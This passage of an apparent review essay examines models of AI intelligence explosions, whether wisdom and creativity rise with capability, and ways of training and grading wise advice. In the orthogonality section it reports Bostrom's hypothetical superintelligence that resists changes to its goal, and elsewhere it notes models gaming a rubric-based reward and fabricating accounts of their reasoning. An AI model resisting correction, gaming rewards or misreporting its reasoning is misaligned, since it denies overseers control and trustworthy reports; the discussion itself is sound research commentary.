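Estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. They also cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. They conclude that r is probably above 1.

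The research institute Epoch AI, which produced these estimates, is more cautious. According to its paper *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. The central estimate for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. For four of the other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress, which amounts to a single data point each. All four central estimates are above 1, but none significantly. Still, software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general. An estimate for the whole American economy is only 0.32.

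The data are also incomplete. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for language models by counting research papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. They also try using OpenAI's staff and computing power to measure research effort, but that leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. If they had been able to include academic research, whose staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, they would probably have found higher returns.

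Most of these models also treat better software as a way to run more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably make little difference to the world. They say that modelling intelligence directly could raise r if greater intelligence helps research far more than greater numbers do, or lower it if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency. An increase in the number of AI researchers therefore doesn't amount to superintelligence, though those researchers could go on to build it.

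### Shortages of labour, computing power and data

The calculations so far assume constant elasticities, but AI's contribution will weaken if research needs something else that stays scarce. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks. Human labour could be one, if AI can write code and run experiments but lacks the taste to choose good projects. Computing power could be another, because experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models all require it.

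Ho and Whitfill estimate how much a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter. They guess that AI laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on staff. In a standard economic model, this implies that adding 1% more research labour without more computing power increases total research effort by only about a third of a percent. The value of r that matters for an explosion is then a third of the original estimate, so 1.4 becomes about 0.47, and all their estimates fall below 1. If experiments and labour cannot substitute for each other at all in the long run, there is no explosion no matter how high r is.

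Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But some experiments have to be large, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much progress they make. Until someone does this on a realistic scale, the estimates of r are weak evidence about whether an explosion is possible, because correcting for computing power can change them by more than their distance from 1.

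Even with plenty of computing power, training itself can have the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If AI made one of two equally costly processes a thousand times more efficient, the total cost would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress may accelerate for a while and then stall until AI also improves the other process. They expect AI to help most where developers can check results easily, such as making an existing model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

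Some advances in algorithms also help mainly in larger training runs, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025. If a developer's computing power stopped growing, such advances might soon help little. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because their computing power was growing. An AI with fixed computing power might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

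Researchers also disagree about whether a lack of data would limit progress. Some argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. If so, an AI that writes excellent code could still run short of data to train its successor. Others think better algorithms mainly let developers get more out of existing data, in which case data should not hold progress back.

Money could loosen several of these limits. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce an even more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this is already happening inside AI companies. In their fuller model, the gains from these economic loops add to those from the research loop, so the total can pass the threshold even when the research loop alone falls short. In the 0.9 case, the research loop supplies about 0.83 of the 1 that the fuller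 condition requires, so the economic loops would need to supply only about 0.17. The economic loops would probably work more slowly, however, because building data centres and chip factories takes years.

### How long each round takes

In the table's 1.1 case, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into just under fifteen years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Few people, if any, expect that to happen literally, but the mathematics is useful for working out what would have to be true for growth to come close.

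Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the usual equations make infinite growth look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. But someone has to design, train and test a new AI before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time.

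He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years, so they satisfy condition 1. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to satisfy it, because their total grows without limit.

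Both conditions must hold. If every round takes at least a week, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, even if each round brings a far larger gain than the last. But small and shrinking gains can be enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Ord therefore thinks infinite growth depends more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one achieves.

Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, satisfies both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published the same example in 1985. The doublings in computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so the model predicts infinite speed at the end of year 4.

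Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers cannot build and test a new chip any faster. The first five doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so speed at the end of year 4 is 32 times its starting value rather than infinite. From then on there are four doublings a year, so speed grows at a constant 16-fold a year and reaches 512 times its starting value by the end of year 5.

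Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Some rounds can be quick. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the AI would probably soon run out of useful changes to make. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He sketches a path in which progress starts at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles at a much higher but constant growth rate, and finally levels off.

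There may be limits to what any intelligence can do, but Ord points out that AI progress could level off well before reaching them, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. So even a real intelligence explosion might not produce a machine that is close to perfect in every respect.

Ord's theorem is a strong objection to taking the infinite curves literally, but it does little to weaken the claim that AI could soon pass human level, because an AGI would not need infinite improvement to become a superintelligence. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

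Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognize from early evidence. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth is accelerating, but not necessarily toward infinity. A measured elasticity above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the elasticity may change as AI improves. He therefore recommends that AI companies report their generation times as well as their models' capabilities.

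### Narrow and broad capabilities

These models each track a single quantity, whether efficiency, speed or capability. Cunningham and colleagues address the breadth claim by separating narrow capability, which is part of the feedback loop, from broad capability. Better algorithms raise broad capability, but it contributes nothing to the loop.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs only narrow capability. Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each gain in efficiency is passed on to it, and on whether that share changes. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate of change the "superelasticity". It is the percentage change in the pass-through when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates if:

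self-feedback elasticity + narrow AI loop + superelasticity > 1

In the earlier case, the self-feedback and the AI loop add up to 1.1. If the superelasticity is −0.3, the total falls to 0.8, and broad capability does not accelerate. Over ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency doubles, but the pass-through falls to an eighth of its starting value. Broad capability then grows at a quarter of its original rate.

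Broad capability still grows, and any further growth would take an AGI past human level. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency initially raises broad capability by 1%. After the ten doublings, broad capability would be about 18 times its starting level, on whatever scale the modeller had chosen. This is smaller than the thousandfold gain in efficiency, but it could still be enough to far surpass humans. Slowing growth in broad capability therefore weakens the claim that an AGI would improve quickly, but not the claim that it would keep improving.

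If the superelasticity in this example stayed at −0.3 indefinitely, broad capability would never rise above about 28 times its starting value, even if efficiency went to infinity. That might be far beyond any human or only slightly beyond, depending on what a 28-fold gain means in practice. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to determine which, but the example shows how a runaway process in AI research could produce limited gains elsewhere.

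Ord reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that one measure of AI can go to infinity while a broader measure stays finite. If an AI made fewer and fewer mistakes at a certain kind of task, the average time between mistakes could become infinite. This would only mean that the AI gets every such task right, and it might still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea. Similarly, Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not enable current kinds of AI to excel at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

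Cunningham and colleagues give a similar reason why the superelasticity could be negative. More computing power might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, while progress in other fields runs short of suitable data. They expect progress to accelerate first in tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and programming. Wisdom may be an example of something hard to verify, since it may lack a reliable training signal.

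The gap may not last, for two reasons. First, progress could spread. An AI working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use, which could help in almost every field. Second, the evidence so far doesn't show a falling pass-through for overall capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore guess that the superelasticity for this score is close to zero. But the ECI only covers abilities that have benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about wisdom or relational skill.

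The model also measures broad capability rather crudely, by its effect on economic output, which combines legal work, nursing, film-making and thousands of other activities. Modelling creativity, wisdom and relational skill separately would require a pass-through for each, and nobody has measured those.

### A model with superintelligence on the scale

Few of these models predict when AGI would become superintelligence, because no level of efficiency obviously marks the start of either. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives explicit dates, but he has to choose those levels himself.

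Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In his model, self-improvement amplifies itself if each gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round. His reproduction number is:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75. Each gain produces another three-quarters as large, so the gains gradually shrink. If R is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

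He puts capability on a scale where current AI is at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of the present research paradigm at 1. He then sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050, 24 years after the start, if AI gave no help with research. This date is broadly in line with surveys of experts. He then varies the parameter *a* and keeps his other assumptions the same.

| Strength of AI's help (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
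|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In these results, the gap between AGI and superintelligence can be 72 years or less than six months, depending on the value of a, which is unknown. Burtsev stresses that no direct measurements determine a and that the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

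The results also depend heavily on where he puts the thresholds. Without any help from AI, his formula gives a gap of 72 years between AGI and superintelligence when the superintelligence threshold is 0.8. The gap is 32 years at 0.7 and 192 years at 0.9. Since both thresholds lie below the limit of 1, AI eventually reaches superintelligence in every scenario. The model therefore assumes that AGI will develop into superintelligence and can't be used as evidence for it.

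The model is more useful for showing how feedback would behave. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 for a while, but this self-amplifying phase begins and ends well before AGI. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Spending more on research can also speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress alone doesn't prove that AI is driving its own acceleration.

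Burtsev agrees with Ord that time is important. However much research effort a laboratory adds, a gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an initial gain can at most double every six months. He also finds that several laboratories could form a self-amplifying network by learning from each other, even if none could be self-amplifying alone.

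The model's main weakness is that it uses a single scale. Burtsev defines capability by how cheaply an AI can complete a fixed set of tasks. He describes this as a measure of research ability, not general intelligence, yet he marks AGI and superintelligence on the same scale. An AI that reached 0.8 by getting much better at research would count as a superintelligence in the model, even if its stories and advice were no better than before.

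## Arguments over whether wisdom comes with greater capability

If AI keeps getting better at research, its advice to people may or may not improve too. Nobody has shown that a machine could never be wise, except by defining wisdom as something that requires having lived a human life. Better arguments suggest that greater capability would not produce wisdom by itself, and that developers would have to work on it separately.

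### Reasons to expect wisdom to follow

The simplest argument that wisdom would come with greater capability is in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", he wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. He meant ethical questions with correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence. He said the same of policy and long-term planning, which depend partly on predicting the results of different policies. People could therefore hand over many hard questions to a superintelligence. If they were unsure how to judge an outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge that outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

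How far wisdom comes with greater capability depends on how much of it is a matter of thinking. A more capable adviser to the widow deciding whether to sell the family house could better predict how long her savings would last, what the house would fetch in five years and how people in her position usually feel after they move. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to how much her memories are worth compared with a secure old age. As Bostrom words his claim, someone who thinks that moral judgements express feelings, and are neither true nor false, could accept it and apply it only to the factual questions. The factual questions would still matter a great deal, because many foolish decisions start with a bad prediction.

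Models can also learn from what people have written about how to live, including advice, biography, fiction and moral philosophy. Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize in a 2024 essay competition, gives a reason to think that models are well suited to learning this way. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* explains that he distinguishes direct optimisation, or searching through the options on the spot, from amortised optimisation, or applying what past data and computation have already taught. A chess player calculating a sequence of moves uses the first, and a cook following her grandmother's recipe uses the second. Laine thinks that much of wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, the kind of process that also produces language models. He adds that AIs may be very good at developing a culture of their own because they are so easy to copy.

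David Manley, a philosopher who helped judge the competition, objected that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise. At best, people know that many generations have refined their way of making arrows and that they are unlikely to do better from scratch; at worst, they copy a harmful custom out of superstition. Some ideas spread only because they are good at spreading. A model that has learned plenty of maxims from the human record therefore still needs to judge when each one applies.

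A third reason is that an AGI would by definition have roughly human-level wisdom, so only the further gain is in question. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts that such an AGI will exist but denies that a machine could be wise at all. It doesn't show that the first systems people call AGI will have ordinary good sense. If AGI is defined as matching people on most cognitive tasks, for example, a system might qualify and still be foolish about the rest.

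Ordinary human wisdom may not be very hard to exceed, either. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imagining and building wise machines* that most people have moments of both wisdom and folly. Someone who gives good advice when rested may give bad advice when angry or rushed. A machine that always matched people's better moments would be wiser on average than nearly everyone. It would still not be wiser than the wisest people at their best, as a superintelligence would have to be.

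### Wisdom as choosing between strategies

Johnson and colleagues, a group of eleven psychologists and computer scientists, begin with the problems that call for wisdom. They call these problems intractable, meaning that analysis cannot solve them. Even a tricky integral doesn't require wisdom, because it has a correct answer. In a 2025 draft of their article, they list seven things that can make a problem intractable. The table gives simple examples.

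| Source of difficulty | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values at stake have no common scale | Choosing between a career and caring for a parent |
| Transformative outcomes | The decision changes what the person wants | Having a first child |
| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them sound probabilities | Planning for an unfamiliar technology |
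| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | Forecasting the weather months ahead |
| A changing process | Past patterns stop holding | Choosing a trade while the job market is in upheaval |
| Unfamiliar situations | The case is far outside available experience | Treating a new disease |
| Too much computation | The best answer would take impossible computing resources | Playing chess perfectly |

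Greater capability could make an AI far better than people at some problems that call for wisdom while helping little with others. Faster computers help directly with problems that require a lot of computation, and an AI with very broad experience would find fewer situations unfamiliar. But a faster computer cannot supply a common measure for weighing a career against the needs of a dying parent. In a chaotic system, even a tenfold improvement in measurement extends a useful forecast by only a limited amount.

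People handle such problems with two kinds of strategy. They use the first kind to propose an answer. It includes rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case", stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice on some occasions. People use the second kind, which is metacognitive, to manage the first. They find the information that a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

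One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She notices that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, which is intellectual humility. She asks a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the colleague's experience less relevant, and then adopts his view. She would have gone wrong by following the rule "trust your judgement", and she couldn't have applied "trust knowledgeable experts" without first working out which of the two doctors was the expert here. Johnson and colleagues call this "perspectival" metacognition, because it involves weighing several people's points of view. They distinguish it from skills such as checking one's memory, which have a clear standard of accuracy.

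They think AI lags mainly in this perspectival kind. Language models can sort mathematics problems by the method that would solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when they should admit they don't know, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of the studies supporting this view date from 2024 and 2025 and tested models weaker than today's, so the gap may have narrowed.

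Johnson and colleagues also explain why ordinary training might not close the gap in wisdom. Training usually rewards a model's output regardless of the reasoning behind it, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. The researchers speculate that evolution built metacognition into the human brain, while people learn most rules of thumb from experience. If so, current designs might not develop metacognition however much they are trained, just as a squirrel can't learn to talk however much language it hears.

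They point out that a language model produces its answer one piece of a word at a time, and that its later layers of computation do not feed back into the earlier ones. This limits the model less than it seems to, because everything it writes becomes part of its next input. A model that writes out its reasoning can use it to correct mistakes and revise its approach. However, the written reasoning is not always reliable, as Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models often fabricate explanations of how they reached their answers.

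Johnson and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first would teach a model to recognize what a case calls for, such as self-doubt, and then act accordingly. The second would ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both were right. In Daphne's case, a model that guessed the right treatment out of misplaced confidence in its own diagnosis would get no reward. Both changes require someone to decide which strategy was right. They suggest judging a model by what a wise person would do, or by how acceptable its explanation is.

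Some of their other proposals would change the systems themselves. One is a checkpoint that makes a model stop and seek outside verification when its confidence falls below a set level. Another would have independently trained models debate before any of them gives a final answer.

To test for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would adapt the dilemmas and scoring methods that psychologists already use with people. The dilemmas would have to be new, because the published ones are in models' training data. Some should concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. They do not think any test can replace experience of a system in the real world, so they want society to adopt such systems slowly.

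These arguments do not settle whether AI could become wiser than people, or how people would know if it had. The difficulty of recognizing superhuman wisdom could be a serious obstacle to achieving it. A person can check a proof line by line even if they could never have found it. People can also recognize some advice as better than anything they would have thought of, but advice that is much wiser than they are may look wrong to them.

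The article is an opinion piece, and its claims about the limits of training are conjectures. If they are correct, developers would need new training methods and tests for wisdom, and perhaps a new model design, all of which people could build.

### Whether practical wisdom needs lived experience

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics but do not seem to acquire practical wisdom. He explains that practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people learn about through experience, and experience takes time. This description fits current models fairly well, since they can prove theorems but have never raised a child or lost a friend. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Johnson similarly describes AI as increasingly like a "child genius" that still needs wisdom from its human parents.

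Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s, argued that experts do not work by applying rules. A learner driver follows a rule about when to change gear, whereas an experienced driver responds to the road without thinking of any rule. Dreyfus thought this kind of skill depends on having a body and caring how things turn out.

In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares today's AI to a mirror because it reflects patterns in what people have already said and done, without having lived through any of it. She worries that people who rely on it for guidance will repeat the past when their problems require something new.

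Part of Dreyfus's argument no longer applies, because he was mainly attacking programs built from hand-written rules. Johnson and colleagues agree with him that nobody could write down enough rules to make a machine wise. Today's models instead learn from examples, which can produce something like an expert's intuition. Oscar Delaney (2024), in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, mentions people who could tell that a patient was in danger without knowing how they knew, and chess masters who struggle to explain their moves. He guesses that AlphaGo would have the same difficulty. Even connected to a language model, it could probably offer only justifications made up afterwards.

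People also learn about experiences they have not had. A celibate priest may give married couples good advice, and readers learn about grief from novels before anyone close to them has died. But priests and readers can draw on their own lives to understand other people's, whereas a language model starts with text. Ord notes that the available training data lacks a lot of information that is hard to put into words or depends on context. For example, a family may know what a silence at the dinner table means but is unlikely to write it down. Ord concludes that a very intelligent system might still lack certain skills because it had no way to train them.

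An AI could fill some of these gaps by following up with the people it advises, but it could learn only as fast as their lives unfold, so Aristotle's remark about time applies to machines too.

The remaining objection is that an adviser with nothing to lose cannot be wise. If being wise means having lived a human life well, then no machine could be wise, however good its advice. But this is true only by definition, and a person in trouble would probably still prefer the better advice. If the objection is instead about how good judgement develops, it shows only that AI needs a kind of training that faster computers can't supply.

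### Whether intelligence brings good aims

In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and resists every attempt to change its goal. He later used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. This is compatible with his claim that a superintelligence would be better at moral thinking, because the paperclip maker might understand better than any philosopher why it is wrong to turn farms into paperclip factories without that understanding changing its goal.

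Bostrom argued that a system would not necessarily adopt better aims as it became more intelligent. If its top goal is X, and it can see that adopting a different goal, Y, would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. It would have the same reason to keep a good goal, so Bostrom thought it very important for designers to choose well at the start. He limited this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and said that people may not have one. Today's language models probably don't either, because their behaviour comes from training on examples and rewards, not from a single written goal.

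Sternberg and Grossmann count moral aims as part of wisdom, so if the orthogonality thesis is true, no amount of intelligence guarantees wisdom as they define it. If wisdom requires only understanding and good reasoning, the paperclip maker could count as wise, which suggests that this definition leaves out something people care about.

However, the thesis concerns what is possible, and developers would not pick goals at random. Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is an especially hard problem for AI research. He suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI could learn their views from their biographies. This proposal makes good use of the AI's understanding, which Bostrom also expects to be excellent, but it leaves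 open how to ensure that the AI always follows the instruction.

Some evidence from people suggests that wisdom and good aims go together. According to Johnson and colleagues, people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. One possible reason is that people deal with the same partners repeatedly and need a good reputation, so even a selfish person often does best by looking after others. An AI far more powerful than people would have less to fear from their disapproval, so the connection might not hold for it.

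Another reply is that understanding and motivation may not be separate. Jacob Sparks, a runner-up in the essay competition, argues that moral reasoning lets people step back from their own motives and seems to challenge the distinction between beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely judging an act to be wrong already involves some motivation to avoid it. If it does, a mind that fully understood ethics would have some motivation to act ethically. According to AI Impacts' summary, Sparks thinks current systems may make morally correct decisions without any true moral reasoning. He does not conclude that machines will become good as they become more intelligent.

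In 2020, the philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai discussed a stricter objection, that intelligent machines cannot be wise because they cannot deliberate about the final goal of their field, as a wise agent must be able to do. The claim that machines cannot do this is doubtful. If a hospital told an AI to promote its patients' health, and one patient preferred six good months to two bad years, the AI would have to consider what health consists of, which is deliberation about the goal.

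Johnson and colleagues suggest focusing less on choosing the right values for an AI and more on teaching it to proceed wisely when values conflict. For instance, it might lean towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful according to any of several competing norms. Applying this rule would still take good judgement, because almost every useful action violates some norm, and doing nothing can also cause harm.

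If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not necessarily bring wisdom that includes good aims. The thesis still allows for a highly intelligent system with good aims, but developers would have to instil those aims and then find a way to check that they had succeeded.

### Grading wise advice

Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not help current designs with tasks that nobody can score clearly. More computing power lets a model make more attempts, but the model learns nothing from them without some way to tell which are better.

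Advice is hard to score because its results are slow and disputed, and because people usually can't see what would have happened otherwise. For example, a couple who stay together on an AI's advice never find out how they would have fared apart.

Researchers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks of this kind. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a second model grade answers against a checklist written for each question, and used the score as the reward. For a question about chest pain, one item might be whether the answer tells the person to get urgent care. On medical questions, using the checklists worked better than asking the grader for a single overall mark.

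Psychologists already have something like a checklist for wisdom in the Berlin criteria, and a developer could try using it as a reward. But the model might learn to do whatever raises the score. A few sentences are enough to acknowledge uncertainty and express respect for other people's values, and a model could add them to every answer, even when the right advice is to leave a violent partner tonight. Johnson and colleagues likewise warn that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

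Another approach is to reward the parts of good judgement that can be checked against later events. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on questions from prediction markets and rewarded it for assigning high probabilities to what happened. Its forecasts became about as accurate as those of o1, a leading OpenAI model from the previous year, and its stated confidence was more reliable. Knowing how confident to be is an important part of wisdom, and developers can train it quickly with questions whose answers they already know but the model does not. However, forecasting questions are designed to have definite answers, so this training does little to teach a model how to handle conflicts between values.

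Developers may also be able to produce a wise AI without rewarding each answer. Chris Leong, another prizewinner, compares four approaches. Developers could train an AI to imitate people they consider wise, or optimise it using human demonstrations and feedback. They could also work out the principles of wisdom and build an adviser around them, or simply give decision-makers a wide assortment of wise principles and anecdotes. Leong originally favoured imitation. It avoids having to score every piece of advice, but someone has to choose whom to imitate, and a successful imitator would be about as wise as those people. Combining the strengths of many advisers might make it somewhat wiser.

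Leong also considers it plausible that wise AIs could help to produce wiser ones, in a "wisdom explosion." This would require each AI to recognize wisdom greater than its own, a difficulty that human graders also face.

The lack of a good training signal is the strongest reason to expect AI to improve more slowly in wisdom than in mathematics and programming. Its wisdom could still improve, because people sometimes become wiser without anyone scoring their decisions. They do so slowly, from a small number of experiences, and nobody yet knows how well a machine could do the same.

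### Philosophy without a known method

A superintelligence might face partly philosophical questions that no counsellor has faced, such as whether copies of a computer program have interests of their own. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the long-term future of AI, argued in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that people understand how science makes progress far better than how philosophy does. Nobody can fully describe the method that good philosophers use, so nobody can simply program it into a machine. Dai worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, which would leave people with great new powers and little idea of how to use them well.

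The 2024 essay competition, which attracted 90 entries, was meant to encourage work on this problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who announced it, argued that people make wiser choices when they have deep and wise thinking to draw on, and that advanced AI will create many new high-stakes decisions. Thane Ruthenis, who won second prize, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of definitions precise enough to work with. He defines philosophy as the search for new ways to divide reality into domains that people can study separately. Manley objected that theoretical physicists do this too, for example when they ask whether strings are a fundamental part of the world, so the definition covers only part of what philosophers do.

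Bradford Saad, another philosopher among the judges, became even more convinced that big theoretical insights into how to automate philosophy are extremely hard to find. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thought that the area needed a lot of work and that far more seemed possible than anyone had done. The competition offered $25,000 in prizes, very little compared with what companies spend on teaching AI to write programs, so the lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence about whether one is possible.

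People may not need to specify a method for doing philosophy. Philosophers have made progress without being able to state exactly how, and language models learned to write grammatical English without a complete set of rules. A model might likewise learn to do philosophy from examples, and Ruthenis himself expects AIs to be capable of both philosophy and wisdom. To go well beyond its examples, a model would need some way to tell good philosophy from bad, and philosophers seldom agree that a question is settled. Dai's argument therefore gives a reason to expect slow progress, but does not show that progress is impossible. It also applies less to everyday wisdom, since a person can give a friend good advice without a theory of ethics.

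Developers might also decide not to build wise AI. Delaney thinks wisdom is more intuitive than carefully reasoned, so people would have to take a wise machine's advice on faith. He would prefer early AGIs to give reasons humans can check. Manley has a similar concern. The essays made him more optimistic that AI could become wise, but also more hesitant about whether people should want it to.

Saad became more hopeful about narrower projects. Gabriel Recchia proposed collections of training examples for skills such as finding errors, breaking a task into parts and spotting misleading statements. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed an AI that maps the philosophical literature and shows which objections nobody has answered. Manley points out that a system like Chappell's could improve human thinking without being wise itself. Greater capability might then lead to wiser decisions even if the machines'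 own judgement never surpassed that of humans.

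## Do creativity and wisdom rise with general ability in people and in AI models?

Chalmers's argument extends to creativity and wisdom only if they rise with the abilities that AI uses to improve itself. In people, creativity rises only weakly with intelligence, and some parts of wisdom hardly rise with it. The links look much stronger across AI models, at least for creative writing, but this is partly because of which models and tests researchers compare.

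### Correlations and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no link) to 1 (they always rise together). The table shows what some correlations would mean for intelligence and creativity if both followed a bell curve.

| Correlation | How often the more intelligent of two random people is also the more creative |
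|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one trait that goes with variation in the other, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 25% for 0.5.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists can summarize this pattern with the general factor of intelligence, or g, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in people's scores across all the tests. It usually accounts for 40 to 50% of that variation.

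The general factor describes a pattern without explaining it. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that some psychologists think a single property, such as the efficiency of a person's brain, causes the whole pattern. Others think each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If there is a single cause, strengthening it should improve everything that depends on it, but if there are many small abilities, improving the ones that mathematics needs might do little for anything else.

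### Intelligence and creativity in people

Most of the research compares intelligence with divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with 45,880 participants (sample size from the test publisher RIOT IQ, 2026) and found an average correlation of 0.17. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) updated her work in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, using 849 correlations from 112 studies and 34,610 people, and found 0.25. They attribute the increase to a correction for measurement error, because the newer studies did not find significantly stronger links than the older ones.

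A person's score on a short test depends partly on luck, and this measurement error hides some of the true link between intelligence and creativity. In a study of 151 children, the original correlation was 0.09, but a later analysis that allowed for measurement error found 0.22. The correlation also depends on how psychologists run the creativity test. Gerwig and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.37 when people took the test under exam-like conditions, were told to be creative and received marks for originality. It made no difference whether the intelligence test measured reasoning or knowledge.

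Divergent thinking only weakly predicts what people go on to create. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, cite reviews in which scores on the unusual-uses task correlated with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only 0.17 to 0.22. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement across 117 estimates from 30 studies. The link was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts or everyday life.

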